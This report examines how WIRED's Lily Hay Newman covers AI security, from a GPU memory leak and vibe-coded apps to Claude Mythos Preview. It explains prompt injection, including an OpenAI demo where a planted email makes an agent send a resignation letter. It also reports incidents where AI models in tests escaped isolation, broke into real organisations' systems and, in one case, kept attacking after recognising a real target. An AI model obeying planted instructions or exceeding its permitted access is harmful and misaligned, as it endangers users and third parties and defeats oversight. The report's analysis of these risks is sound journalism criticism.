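# How Lily Hay Newman presents AI security risks to a general audience

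## Who is Lily Hay Newman, and what can the AI coverage be judged from?

Lily Hay Newman is a senior writer at WIRED, the American technology magazine, and covers information security, digital privacy and hacking. That beat now includes AI, and Newman has written about a memory flaw in graphics processors, vibe coding (making software by describing it to an AI model, often without reviewing the code) and Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the AI company Anthropic. Many WIRED readers do not work in security, and for some of them a story like these will be the first they read about a particular AI risk.

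The text of WIRED's articles was not available, so this analysis draws on biographical pages, other people's accounts of Newman's stories and the research behind those stories. This is a serious limit, because framing depends heavily on wording and order, which second-hand accounts preserve badly.

### Career

Newman came to security from general technology reporting. According to *Lily Hay Newman*, a speaker page from the Austin festival SXSW, she was a technology reporter at the online magazine Slate before joining WIRED. She was also the staff writer for Future Tense, a joint project of Slate, Arizona State University and the New America Foundation, a Washington think tank. Her work has also appeared in Gizmodo, Fast Company, IEEE Spectrum and Popular Mechanics. IEEE Spectrum is the magazine of a professional body for engineers and Popular Mechanics is sold to the general public, so she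 has written for readers with and without technical training.

InfoconDB's *Lily Hay Newman*, an entry in a catalogue of security conferences, adds that she lives in New York City, but the rest of its biography is worded so much like the SXSW page that it does little to confirm it. SXSW also notes that participants supply its programme descriptions, so its text is closer to a self-description than an independent profile. Both pages list Newman as a staff writer, a post she held before her current one.

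### The security beat

Security reporters do rather different jobs. According to Zero Day's *About the Author*, Kim Zetter wrote for WIRED for thirteen years and broke stories about surveillance by the National Security Agency and the FBI, state espionage and cyber warfare, and election security. This is investigative work, often about governments. New America's profile *Fahmida Rashid* describes a different career, with more than a decade spent analysing news events and explaining security technology to IT professionals, business managers and consumers.

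Much of the routine work lies between the two. A researcher finds a flaw in a product, tells the manufacturer privately, allows time for a fix and then publishes. The reporter interviews the researcher, asks the manufacturer for comment, looks for an outside expert to judge how much the flaw matters, and tells readers whether an update exists. Such a story has a specific flaw, a company responsible for it and usually an update to install. Some AI risks fit that pattern easily, but a model that is very good at breaking into other people's systems fits it less well, since the model may be working as designed.

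### Reported stories, columns and roundups

In a reported story, the writer gathers statements and documents and attributes each claim to whoever made it. If Newman quotes a researcher who thinks AI companies are reckless, that opinion is the researcher's. Newman chooses whom to interview, how much space to give the quotation and whose response to include. These choices are evidence about the coverage, but weaker evidence than a signed opinion would be, since a reporter may quote someone at length because the person is influential, or found the flaw and is the only one who can explain it.

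Opinion columns, by contrast, present the writer's own views, and outlets usually label them. CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, put the label "Commentary" on *AI doesn't have to go rogue to break the world* (2026), an essay by the security technologist Bruce Schneier. It opens in the first person and warns that AI could exploit loopholes in tax law, finance and democracy without any malicious intent. If Newman quoted the same warning in a WIRED news story, it would be a mistake to count it as her position rather than Schneier's.

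Headlines need similar care. Editors at most magazines write them or at least have the final say, so an alarming headline on an article by Newman may not be Newman's wording.

WIRED's "Security News This Week" is a third format, a weekly roundup of short items that summarise other outlets' work. WIRED chooses the items and writes the summaries, but the interviews and documents behind them come from elsewhere, so a dramatic phrase in an item about AI may come from the original story. A missing caveat also means less in an item of a few sentences than it would in a feature. The roundup therefore gives some idea of what WIRED thought worth mentioning in a given week, but it is a poor guide to how Newman would report the same subject at length.

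### Newman's own words on AI

Interviews, panels and public posts could avoid this difficulty, because reporters speak for themselves there, without an editor or quoted expert. A search found none in which Newman discusses AI, but it was not exhaustive, and a podcast or panel recording may well exist.

It did turn up one radio interview, from the years at Slate. KCRW's *Lily Hay Newman* lists a segment called "The Battle Over Private Search" on *Press Play with Madeleine Brand*, a programme on the Los Angeles-area public station. The segment covered Apple's partnership with a small startup on private web searching, announced that week at Apple's Worldwide Developers Conference. KCRW gives no date, but the description matches Apple's June 2014 announcement that its Safari browser would offer the search engine DuckDuckGo, so the interview probably dates from then. Newman was therefore discussing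 privacy with a general audience well before the current wave of AI products, but the interview has no bearing on AI.

Conference records provide even less evidence. On 9 March 2019, Newman appeared at SXSW in an hour-long event presented by Booz Allen Hamilton, a consulting firm with large US government contracts. Her SXSW page gives no title or topic for the event, and the sponsorship isn't evidence of what she said there or what she thinks of the firm's business. InfoconDB lists no talks under its heading for her presentations. No Slate article by Newman on AI was found either, which leaves this report with no AI coverage from before her time at WIRED to judge.

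So the coverage has to be judged from other people's records of it, and these are good evidence for different things. A research paper that Newman reported on shows what the researchers found and how they described the danger. If a later account has WIRED describing the flaw in much the same terms, the framing probably began with the researchers. The paper cannot show which of their findings Newman left out. A company or university that mentions its appearance in WIRED is good evidence that Newman spoke to its people, but it will tend to repeat the flattering part, while critics of an article tend to repeat the unflattering part. If any of these sources doesn't mention something, that doesn't show the article left it out. A summary of a story may contain no comment from the manufacturer even though the story itself quoted one at length.

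### Terms

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or hardware that an attacker can use. An exploit is a working method of attack that uses one. Researchers can find a great many vulnerabilities and have working exploits for only a few of them, so a story that reports the number of vulnerabilities as if it were the number of exploits makes the danger look more immediate than it is.

Prompt injection is an attack specific to AI systems, in which an attacker puts instructions in text the system will read so that the system follows them. It works because a language model takes in its user's request and the material it is working on as one run of text, and has no fully reliable way to tell commands from content. Suppose an assistant has access to someone's inbox, and an attacker sends an email with a hidden line telling the assistant to forward private messages to an outside address. When the owner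 asks for a summary of the day's mail, the assistant reads the hidden line along with everything else and may follow it.

Red teaming means testing a system by attacking it with its owner's permission. Testers can use the same techniques as criminals. When an AI company pays for the test, it commonly decides what the testers may try and how much of the result to publish, so a reporter who relies on the findings has to take those limits into account.

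Framing is the choice of what a story treats as the problem, its cause, its victims and its remedy, and it is separate from accuracy. *I Want Better Reporting on AI Genie Behavior* (2026), by Schneier, criticizes a September 2026 *New York Times* report about OpenAI's systems and US government websites. The headline described the systems as "going rogue". In one incident, according to the article, OpenAI's technology tried to hack the Education Department's website to gather data. Schneier prefers the term "genie behavior" for when an AI system completes its task in a way the person who set the task did not want or intend. He argues that "going rogue" shifts responsibility away from the people who give the instructions, who are often the AI companies themselves. He also objects that the press now uses "hacking" for almost any unintended action by an AI system.

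Both descriptions of the Education Department incident fit the same facts, but they lead to different remedies. If the machine went rogue, the natural response is to contain it. Schneier attributes the incident to whoever set the task and its limits, which makes the company responsible for the result. A security reporter could also start with the website and ask whether it had a vulnerability, whether the department had fixed it, and whose data was at risk. The story would then read much like coverage of any other attempted break-in, with the AI system as the attacker.

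## Does the coverage treat AI flaws as ordinary security bugs?

The two AI stories most closely linked to Newman concern ordinary security bugs, one in graphics chips and one in a company's database. A reporter could cover both accurately with little explanation of how AI works. Treating AI flaws as ordinary bugs works less well for insecure AI-written code, which no single update can fix, and worst for prompt injection, which nobody knows how to fix completely.

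### A memory flaw in graphics chips

In January 2024, Newman and her WIRED colleague Matt Burgess reported a memory flaw in graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do much of the computing for AI models. It was almost certainly LeftoverLocals, which the security company Trail of Bits disclosed on 16 January. According to SiliconANGLE's *Researchers disclose vulnerability in GPUs from AMD, Apple and Qualcomm* (2024), WIRED reported that discovery the same day.

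A GPU has a small, fast area called local memory, where programs keep numbers they need repeatedly. On the vulnerable chips, nothing reliably cleared this memory between programs, so one program could read what the previous one had left behind, even if the two belonged to different users.

*LeftoverLocals* (Trail of Bits, 2024) shows how to recover a chatbot's answers this way. The researchers used a large AMD graphics card with 84 groups of processors, each with 64 kilobytes of local memory, so about 5.5 megabytes could leak every time the chatbot ran a calculation on the card. The chatbot was a fairly small open-source model with about 33 layers of calculation, so about 181 megabytes could leak per query.

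The attacker's program repeatedly reads the leftover memory while the victim's chatbot is running. Across all the layers, it collects about 80 megabytes of the model's weights, the numbers set during training. This is only part of the model, but it is enough for the attacker to identify which public model the victim is using and then download a full copy.

The attacker next looks for the final layer, which produces the next word or part of a word. That layer's weights take up about 128 megabytes, too much to steal, but the downloaded copy already contains them. The calculation's only other input is a list of numbers of about 4 kilobytes, which fits into local memory and leaks in full. With both, the attacker can redo the calculation and get the word the victim sees. Repeating this reproduces the answer, with a few words missing, duplicated or replaced by similar ones.

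The danger was narrower than this suggests, because the attacker had to be running a program on the same machine already. Trail of Bits thought big cloud providers were unlikely to share GPUs in a way that allowed the attack, although it had no conclusive evidence. Its attempt to read the memory from a web page failed. The researchers also replaced one of the chatbot's calculation routines with their own to keep the demonstration simple. They name no actual victims, but that is weak reassurance because a theft would leave almost no trace. People running AI models on shared machines were the most exposed.

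SiliconANGLE wrote that the flaw may affect millions of GPUs, but a general reader also needs to know that the attacker must have a program on the machine. SiliconANGLE also said that GPUs from 11 companies were tested, but Trail of Bits tested 11 devices from seven companies. Small errors like this are one reason to be careful with second-hand accounts of WIRED's stories too.

Trail of Bits could specify a full fix, which was to clear the memory before any other program could read it. Manufacturers took much longer to get that fix onto people's devices. The researchers gave them 125 days before publishing. By then Apple had fixed its A17 and M3 processors, but a MacBook Air with the older M2 was still vulnerable when tested six days before publication. Qualcomm had a patch for some devices, and Imagination, a British chip designer, had released one in December. AMD was still investigating.

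CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates the disclosure of security flaws, advised GPU users to keep their devices up to date, which is the usual advice at the end of a security story. But AMD had no fix of its own on the day of disclosure, although Google was due to release one that day for ChromeOS computers with AMD chips. AMD's security bulletin, *GPU Memory Leaks*, dates the company's own first fixes to May 2024. These add an operating mode that can slow the GPU down and is off by default, so installing the update does not protect anyone until an administrator turns the mode on. In July 2025, AMD was still planning to release drivers for some of its cards that October.

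LeftoverLocals was also a hardware bug that affected AI, but it could expose data from image processing or scientific computing as well. Trail of Bits mentioned chatbots in the title of its report and argued that security experts had not rigorously reviewed much of the technology underlying AI. If Newman and Burgess stressed the AI angle, they were probably following the researchers' emphasis.

### The DeepSeek database

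The reference list in *What is DeepSeek*, a University of Calgary class blog post, credits Newman and Burgess with a WIRED story about the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, "Exposed DeepSeek database revealed chat prompts and internal data", dated 29 January 2025.

The cloud security company Wiz found a DeepSeek database open to the public internet. It held more than a million lines of logs, including chat histories and secret keys, and a visitor could take full control of it. DeepSeek secured it promptly after Wiz reported the problem.

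This flaw had nothing to do with how a language model works. An online shop could leave its customer database open in the same way, though chat logs may be more revealing than a list of orders. The harm was more immediate than with LeftoverLocals because real users' conversations were already accessible. Those users had no update to install and depended on DeepSeek to close the database. Closing it could not recover any data already copied.

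### Vibe coding and open source

Newman's authorship of the vibe coding story is unconfirmed, so the story is better evidence about WIRED than about Newman. Checkmarx, which sells tools for finding flaws in code, lists it under 6 October 2025 beside WIRED's logo. Checkmarx's page *Vibe Coding Is the New Open Source* gives the full headline, which ends "in the Worst Way Possible", and a one-sentence summary, but no author. According to the summary, developers are relying on AI-generated code as they once relied on open source, and risk introducing critical security failures.

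Open-source software is code that anyone may read, use and change. Most modern programs contain a lot of it, and developers often include it without checking it themselves. AI-written code creates a similar trust problem. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026), a review of earlier research, cites evidence that developers skip checks on AI output and rate it as more secure than human-written code, despite evidence to the contrary.

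AI tools can also spread the same weakness to many programs, as a popular software library can. In *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code*, Kahn and Hastings (2026) gave ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and Google Gemini identical requests for automation scripts. Every script had exploitable vulnerabilities, and 14 of the 17 types of vulnerability appeared in code from at least two of the three products. An AI tool, Claude Code, reviewed the scripts, so the exact counts deserve some caution.

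Part of the explanation may be open source itself. Lawfare, a site on law and national security, notes that models learn from public code and may pick up insecure practices from it. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents also copy flaws from the project they are working on. They gave agents the same task in two versions of real C and C++ projects. Existing code that did a similar job elsewhere in the project was secure in one version and insecure in the other. The share of secure solutions was on average 35.4% lower in the insecure version.

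The agents in that test included recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Warning them to be careful reduced the copying but did not stop it. When the researchers asked the agents to review their own flawed code, they identified the flaw in 69.9% of cases, so lack of knowledge does not explain most of the mistakes. Insecure neighbouring programs had a much smaller effect in a separate test with new web applications, lowering the share of correct and secure results by 3.4%.

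The comparison with open source is weakest on how flaws get fixed, which is also the best argument for the phrase "the worst way possible". When someone finds a flaw in an open-source library, its maintainers can publish a corrected version for everyone who uses it. If an AI model writes the same kind of flaw into a thousand apps, each owner has to find and fix it. Many of those owners chose vibe coding because they could not write the software themselves.

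In *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, Deng, Fan and Meng (2026) audited 200 publicly available apps in which AI had written at least 90% of the code. AI tools searched for flaws, and two of the researchers then checked each remaining candidate by hand. They confirmed 1,186 vulnerabilities, and 91% of the apps had at least one. About two-thirds of the vulnerabilities were of high or critical severity.

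One app let in anyone who entered a registered email address, because the AI had left a note in the code to add the password check later and nobody did. Another, a healthcare platform, exposed a large amount of customer information. Making the code of all 200 apps public was not enough to prevent these flaws. Defenders of open source have long argued that public code becomes safer because many people can inspect it.

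Other studies give lower rates, mostly because they test code samples or single files rather than whole apps. *Securing AI-Generated Code* cites one in which 45% of AI-written samples failed security tests, and another in which 12.1% of 7,703 AI-attributed files on the code-sharing site GitHub had a detectable weakness. An app contains many files, so it has many more chances to fail. Researchers also disagree about whether newer models write safer code. The study with the 45% figure found no improvement, whereas Sun and colleagues cite evidence that newer models make fewer such mistakes, though some remain.

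The audit by Deng and colleagues supports the story's basic warning, but it does not prove that people would have written safer apps. The researchers set their results beside industry-wide figures but warned against a direct comparison. The people at risk are an app's users, who usually cannot tell how its owner made it. In the researchers' tests, better instructions and more security-focused coding tools reduced the number of flaws but did not eliminate them.

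WIRED's one-sentence summary attributes the failures to the developers who introduced them. That is fair when a professional skips a review, but less so when a beginner was told the coding tool would produce a working app. Deng and colleagues trace many flaws to the agents as well as to their users. A story that mentioned only careless developers would understate the responsibility of the companies that sell these tools, but the summary is too short to show whether WIRED's story did this.

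### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is a harder test of whether AI flaws can be treated as ordinary security bugs. Neither the GPU story nor the DeepSeek story is about prompt injection, so it bears on the framing itself rather than on Newman's use of it.

Security professionals often compare prompt injection with SQL injection, an old attack in which someone types database commands into a form on a website. Poorly written software passes the text to the database, which runs it. Programmers can prevent this by sending commands and data separately, so the database never treats a visitor's text as a command.

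The UK's National Cyber Security Centre published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* in December 2025. In it, David C, a technical director at the centre, argues that comparing the two attacks is dangerous. Developers can prevent SQL injection by separating commands from data, but a language model doesn't allow that separation. Labeling the data or training a model to prioritize its user's instructions only makes an attack less likely to succeed. David C therefore thinks prompt injection may never be fully preventable the way SQL injection is.

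OpenAI reached much the same conclusion later that month. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes the company's defences for Atlas, a web browser with an AI agent that can click and type for its user. OpenAI trained another AI system to attack the agent, then used the successful attacks to train the agent to resist them. In one demonstration, the attacking system placed a malicious email in a user's inbox. When the user asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent sent the chief executive a resignation letter instead.

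OpenAI describes this work as finding and patching exploits, which makes it sound like ordinary bug fixing. But in the same post, it concedes that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and compares it to scams. This admission is somewhat more credible because OpenAI has a commercial interest in people trusting Atlas. Its claim that the new defences can substantially reduce the risk is harder to judge because the post doesn't give the agent's failure rate before or after the update.

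Willison (2025), a programmer and blogger, rejects the argument that, because no security measure is perfect, a defence that works 99% of the time is good enough. The standard protection against SQL injection works every time if programmers apply it correctly, and they can fix any mistakes they make. A defence that fails once in a hundred attempts is much weaker, because an attacker can usually try again.

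Ordinary bugs can also stay unfixed for a long time, as the LeftoverLocals GPU flaw did, but engineers knew how to repair that flaw completely and had to get the repair onto the devices. Prompt injection differs because engineers had no complete repair to distribute, at least as David C and OpenAI described it in late 2025. Defences may have improved in the year since.

When a researcher tricks an AI assistant and its maker blocks that attack, a reporter might end the story with "the company has fixed the flaw." That may be true of that attack and still mislead readers, because a differently worded attack might work. David C's main advice to developers is to limit what the system can do, so that an assistant reading a stranger's email has no more power than the stranger would. OpenAI advises users to keep the agent logged out of accounts it doesn't need, give it narrow tasks, and check before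 approving a purchase or an email.

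## How does the coverage weigh company claims and warnings of catastrophe?

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but withheld it from the public because it was so good at breaking into software. The company itself held most of the evidence of that ability.

Newman's WIRED story about Mythos is headlined "Anthropic's Mythos Will Force a Cybersecurity Reckoning—Just Not the One You Think". No remarks by Newman about Mythos or AI hype turned up outside the magazine, so there is no usable record of her position. But the disagreement among experts is well documented, and any security reporter covering the announcement had to decide whom to believe.

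### What Anthropic claimed

Anthropic wrote in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that Mythos had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser. The company concluded that AI models could now beat "all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting such flaws. It warned that if the ability spread to careless or hostile users, the consequences for economies, public safety and national security could be severe.

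Anthropic expected other developers to have similar models before long, so it gave the makers of important software a head start on fixing flaws. Apple, Google and Microsoft were among the launch partners, and more than 40 other organisations also got access. Anthropic said it needed better safeguards before it could offer models this capable to everyone. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) adds that Anthropic's main worry was the model's skill at turning flaws into complete attacks.

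The announcement gave three examples, all patched by then. The first was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The second was a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, which many programs use to play video. In the third, Mythos combined several flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the system that runs most servers, to give an ordinary user complete control of a machine.

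The ages make good headlines but don't measure how much damage a flaw could do. The OpenBSD flaw let an attacker crash a machine remotely, but not take it over. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, say the FFmpeg flaw was not critical and would be hard to exploit. The Linux attack was the most serious of the three. The run that found the OpenBSD flaw cost less than $50, but it was one of a thousand runs that cost almost $20,000 in total, and nobody could have known in advance which would succeed.

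The most quoted comparison tested how often Anthropic's models could build working exploits from a set of flaws in the Firefox browser. Claude Opus 4.6, the company's previous best model, succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos succeeded 181 times. But Opus had found those flaws, Firefox's developers had already fixed them, and the test imitated part of the browser without its sandbox, the barrier that keeps a hijacked web page away from the rest of the computer. The result compares the two models and does not mean that Mythos had 181 ways into anyone's browser.

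Even careful critics blurred this distinction. In *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, published on the blog Schneier on Security, Bruce Schneier and David Lie wrote that Mythos had turned Firefox flaws it found into 181 "usable attacks".

Anthropic could not publish most of its evidence because more than 99% of the flaws were still unpatched. It published cryptographic fingerprints of some of its documents so that outsiders can later confirm the documents existed in April. Carlini and colleagues concede that the fingerprints don't reveal what the documents contain. Outside contractors had also reviewed 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of cases. From this, the researchers estimated that they had over a thousand additional critical flaws. The estimate holds only if the 198 reports were typical, but Anthropic sent the most severe bugs for review first.

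Schneier and Lie called the published examples a "highlight reel" and asked how often Mythos had reported flaws that did not exist. Carlini and colleagues had a partial answer, because they mostly looked for memory errors, which a standard tool can confirm automatically, and had found no false alarms in FFmpeg. The question was still a good one for other kinds of flaw.

### Turning point, small step or marketing?

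Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, thought the alarm was justified. In Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*, he estimated that freely downloadable models would catch up at finding bugs in about six months. Every ransomware gang could then find and exploit bugs at minimal cost. Mythos's hacking skill came from general improvements in coding and reasoning, not from training specifically to hack. Every large AI company was pursuing the same improvements, so one company's restraint could only delay the threat.

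The best outside evidence for this view came from the AI Security Institute, a British government body that tested the model. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which the institute estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. However, the simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access to the network, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

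Schneier on Security also carried a calmer assessment, *What Anthropic’s Mythos Means for the Future of Cybersecurity*, which calls the model "a real but incremental step". It warns against dismissing the model, because people get used to each small advance and overlook the total. Even if last year's models could have found the same flaws, those of five years ago could not. According to the essay, phones, browsers and big internet services should cope because their makers can update them quickly. The greater worry is cars, industrial equipment and household devices that rarely or never get updates. This is probably the most useful distinction for general readers, who can't influence Anthropic but can do something about an old router.

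David Lindner, the security chief of Contrast Security, doubted that finding flaws was the problem. He told Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Anthropic caused panic that Mythos will expose cybersecurity weak spots*, that companies already have many known vulnerabilities that they never fix. He added that many attackers get in by impersonating a boss or an IT worker, and that Mythos does little to stop that.

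Lindner cited the 99% of flaws that remained unpatched, but this is weaker evidence than it looks, because Anthropic had spent only weeks on the search and people had to check reports before sending them out. His argument can also support the opposite conclusion, since a model that quickly turns known flaws into working attacks makes them more dangerous if companies leave them unfixed. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by June the company's partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, all of which somebody would have to fix.

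In *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, Newport, a computer scientist and author, argues that the announcement was largely hype. He points out that Anthropic had already credited Opus 4.6 with finding more than 500 previously unknown flaws. On one security benchmark, Mythos scored 83.1% to Opus's 66.6%, which he considers solid progress but nothing like a nightmare. The security company Aisle also tested eight small, cheap models on a flaw that Anthropic had showcased, and all eight found it. Newport advises readers to discount almost everything AI companies claim until someone independent has checked it.

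The Aisle result is less damaging than it sounds. Aisle acknowledged, in a caveat quoted in a reader's comment under Newport's essay, that it gave the models the faulty piece of code directly, often with hints. Mythos had to search whole projects. Newport's comparisons also focus more on finding flaws than on exploiting them, where the biggest jump was reported. The British tests provided some of the independent checking he asked for and found a real improvement over Opus.

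Some sceptics suspected a more mundane reason for the restricted release. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen asked whether Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve everyone. Anthropic has since widened access, announcing in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) that the model's successor was available in one of its security products. The wider access is equally consistent with Anthropic having waited for better safeguards or for more computing power.

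### The HAWK attack

In July, Mythos produced a result that was easier for outsiders to check. It concerned HAWK, a digital signature scheme, which is a method of proving that a message or software update comes from its supposed sender. HAWK's designers built it to withstand future quantum computers. It was a candidate for a US government standard and had survived two years of expert review.

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how the model Mythos, working with one researcher, found a better attack on the cryptographic scheme HAWK in about 60 hours, at a cost of roughly $100,000. HAWK's security depends on a hard problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Earlier work had proved that a certain kind of symmetry in the grid would permit an attack if anyone could find it efficiently, and Mythos found one. The researcher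 was not an expert in this branch of cryptography and mostly gave advice on managing the project.

The attack halves HAWK's effective key size. Because the difficulty of an attack grows exponentially with key size, the expected work for the smallest version of HAWK fell from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remained impractical to attack, but HAWK would have needed keys twice as long to regain its strength, which removed much of its appeal.

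Nobody's data was at risk, because HAWK was not in use. *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026), published by Leiden University, which has a researcher on the HAWK team, calls the method experimental. According to The Hacker News (2026), HAWK's designers confirmed the attack and withdrew the method the day after Anthropic published. Their confirmation is especially convincing because they were conceding a flaw in their own work.

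Anthropic announced a second result the same day, against a weakened form of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. This form has seven of the usual ten rounds of scrambling. Mythos made the best known attack on it 200 to 800 times faster, but the attacker would still need an impossible amount of data. AI had not broken AES itself. Cryptography Engineering (2026), a specialist blog, called the two results "very different in quality".

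HAWK is evidence against Newport's suggestion that Mythos might be little more than Opus tuned for a few benchmarks. It is weaker evidence about whether criminals could use the model to attack a hospital, because the work was mathematical and such an attack requires finding a way into a working network.

### AI agents that broke into real systems

A week before the HAWK announcement, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from an isolated test environment through a previously unknown flaw. The models then got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face wrote that the attack matched a scenario "the industry has been forecasting", according to Scientific American. In April, Newport had cited Hugging Face's chief executive as one of the sceptics.

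Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. The models were taking part in hacking exercises and had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. The models mostly used basic methods such as exploiting weak passwords, and in the most serious case one reached a database holding several hundred rows of real data.

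Anthropic considers this closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, in which a model acts against its developers' intentions. It saw no sign of a model pursuing its own goal. That interpretation protects the reputation of Anthropic's models, though it means admitting carelessness. It fits some of the evidence better than the rest. One older model, Claude Opus 4.7, continued its attack after identifying the target as real in its written reasoning, while a newer research model stopped. Anthropic said it was discussing an outside review with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems.

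*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the European Commission might open formal investigations in December or January. The Commission confirmed only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies. The EU's AI Act exempts research, and legal experts disagree with Bloomberg's sources about whether the law covers incidents during testing.

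### Present harm and forecasts of catastrophe

A reporter could reasonably give more weight to harm that has already happened than to predicted harm. By that standard, Mythos was a smaller story in April than the exposed DeepSeek database had been, because Anthropic had named no victims and DeepSeek had left real conversations open to anyone.

The July disclosures show a weakness in this rule. Anthropic dates the earliest of its incidents to April, when commentators were arguing about whether the danger from Mythos was real. Neither Anthropic nor the two affected organisations it had reached had noticed the break-ins. A harm can exist for months before a reporter can know about it, and in these cases the records were in Anthropic's files.

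However, the incidents support only some of the warnings. Anthropic's announcement was mostly about criminals and hostile states, but these break-ins came from AI companies' own tests. Claude's three break-ins also took far less skill than Mythos had shown, so better passwords might have helped more than a better model for finding bugs.

Newport quotes a forecast of catastrophe from the *New York Times* columnist Thomas Friedman, who warned that if such a tool were widely available, every criminal, terrorist organisation and country could hack any major infrastructure. The British tests support a much narrower claim about weakly defended networks. Schneier and Lie expected Mythos to be least capable with industrial controls and medical devices, because its training data probably included less of that software. But they feared that an attacker who knew such systems well could supply the missing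 expertise.

A warning that arrives after the first attack is too late to be much use, because the owner of a hospital scanner or a factory controller may need years to replace it. A reporter can warn them earlier, without adopting Friedman's forecast, by describing what the model has done in tests and what an attacker would still need.

### What each kind of source knows and wants

Company researchers know the most because they can see failed attempts, false alarms and unpublished flaws, but they also have something to sell. In the Mythos announcement, Anthropic included a price list and argued that the United States and its allies must keep a "decisive lead" in AI, a policy that would suit an American AI company. The July disclosure is more credible on the basic facts because it embarrassed Anthropic.

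Independent researchers can point out what is missing from a company's account, but they usually cannot run an unreleased model. They may also gain attention from a strong verdict. In Schneier on Security's *Claude Mythos Is Mostly “Marketing Hype”* (2026), an interview from April, Schneier was much more dismissive than in the essay about incremental steps. Readers could have come away with quite different impressions of his view depending on which one a reporter quoted.

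Security vendors see real attacks on their customers, and they have conflicting interests. Fear of hackers helps them sell protection, but investors may decide that AI will replace their products. CRN's *Anthropic Claude Mythos Won’t ‘Reshape Cybersecurity’* reported that shares in several large vendors fell after the announcement. CRN thought the reaction made little sense because most of those companies' work has little to do with finding bugs. Palo Alto Networks, which called Mythos a "game changer" according to Fortune (2026), was a launch partner. Unlike most critics, it could test the model on its own code, but it also had a reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic.

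Officials vary more as sources. The AI Security Institute had access to Mythos and no product to sell, which made it an unusually valuable source. The European Commission can demand information from companies, but as a regulator it also has an interest in showing that its powers are needed. US agencies received briefings from Anthropic while their government was fighting the company in court. The government had tried to label Anthropic a supply chain risk after a dispute over military use of its models, and this conflict might have influenced American officials' opinions of Mythos.

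Reporters can also have a personal stake in the companies they cover. Platformer's columnist began his piece by disclosing that his fiancé works at Anthropic, and gave this as one reason he consulted outside experts.

Newman's two best-documented AI stories began with discoveries by security companies, Trail of Bits for the graphics chips and Wiz for the DeepSeek database. Those companies gain publicity from such findings, but the chip manufacturers and DeepSeek could check them against their own systems. In April, by contrast, the company making the claim about Mythos also held most of the evidence. No usable source lists the people Newman interviewed about Mythos.
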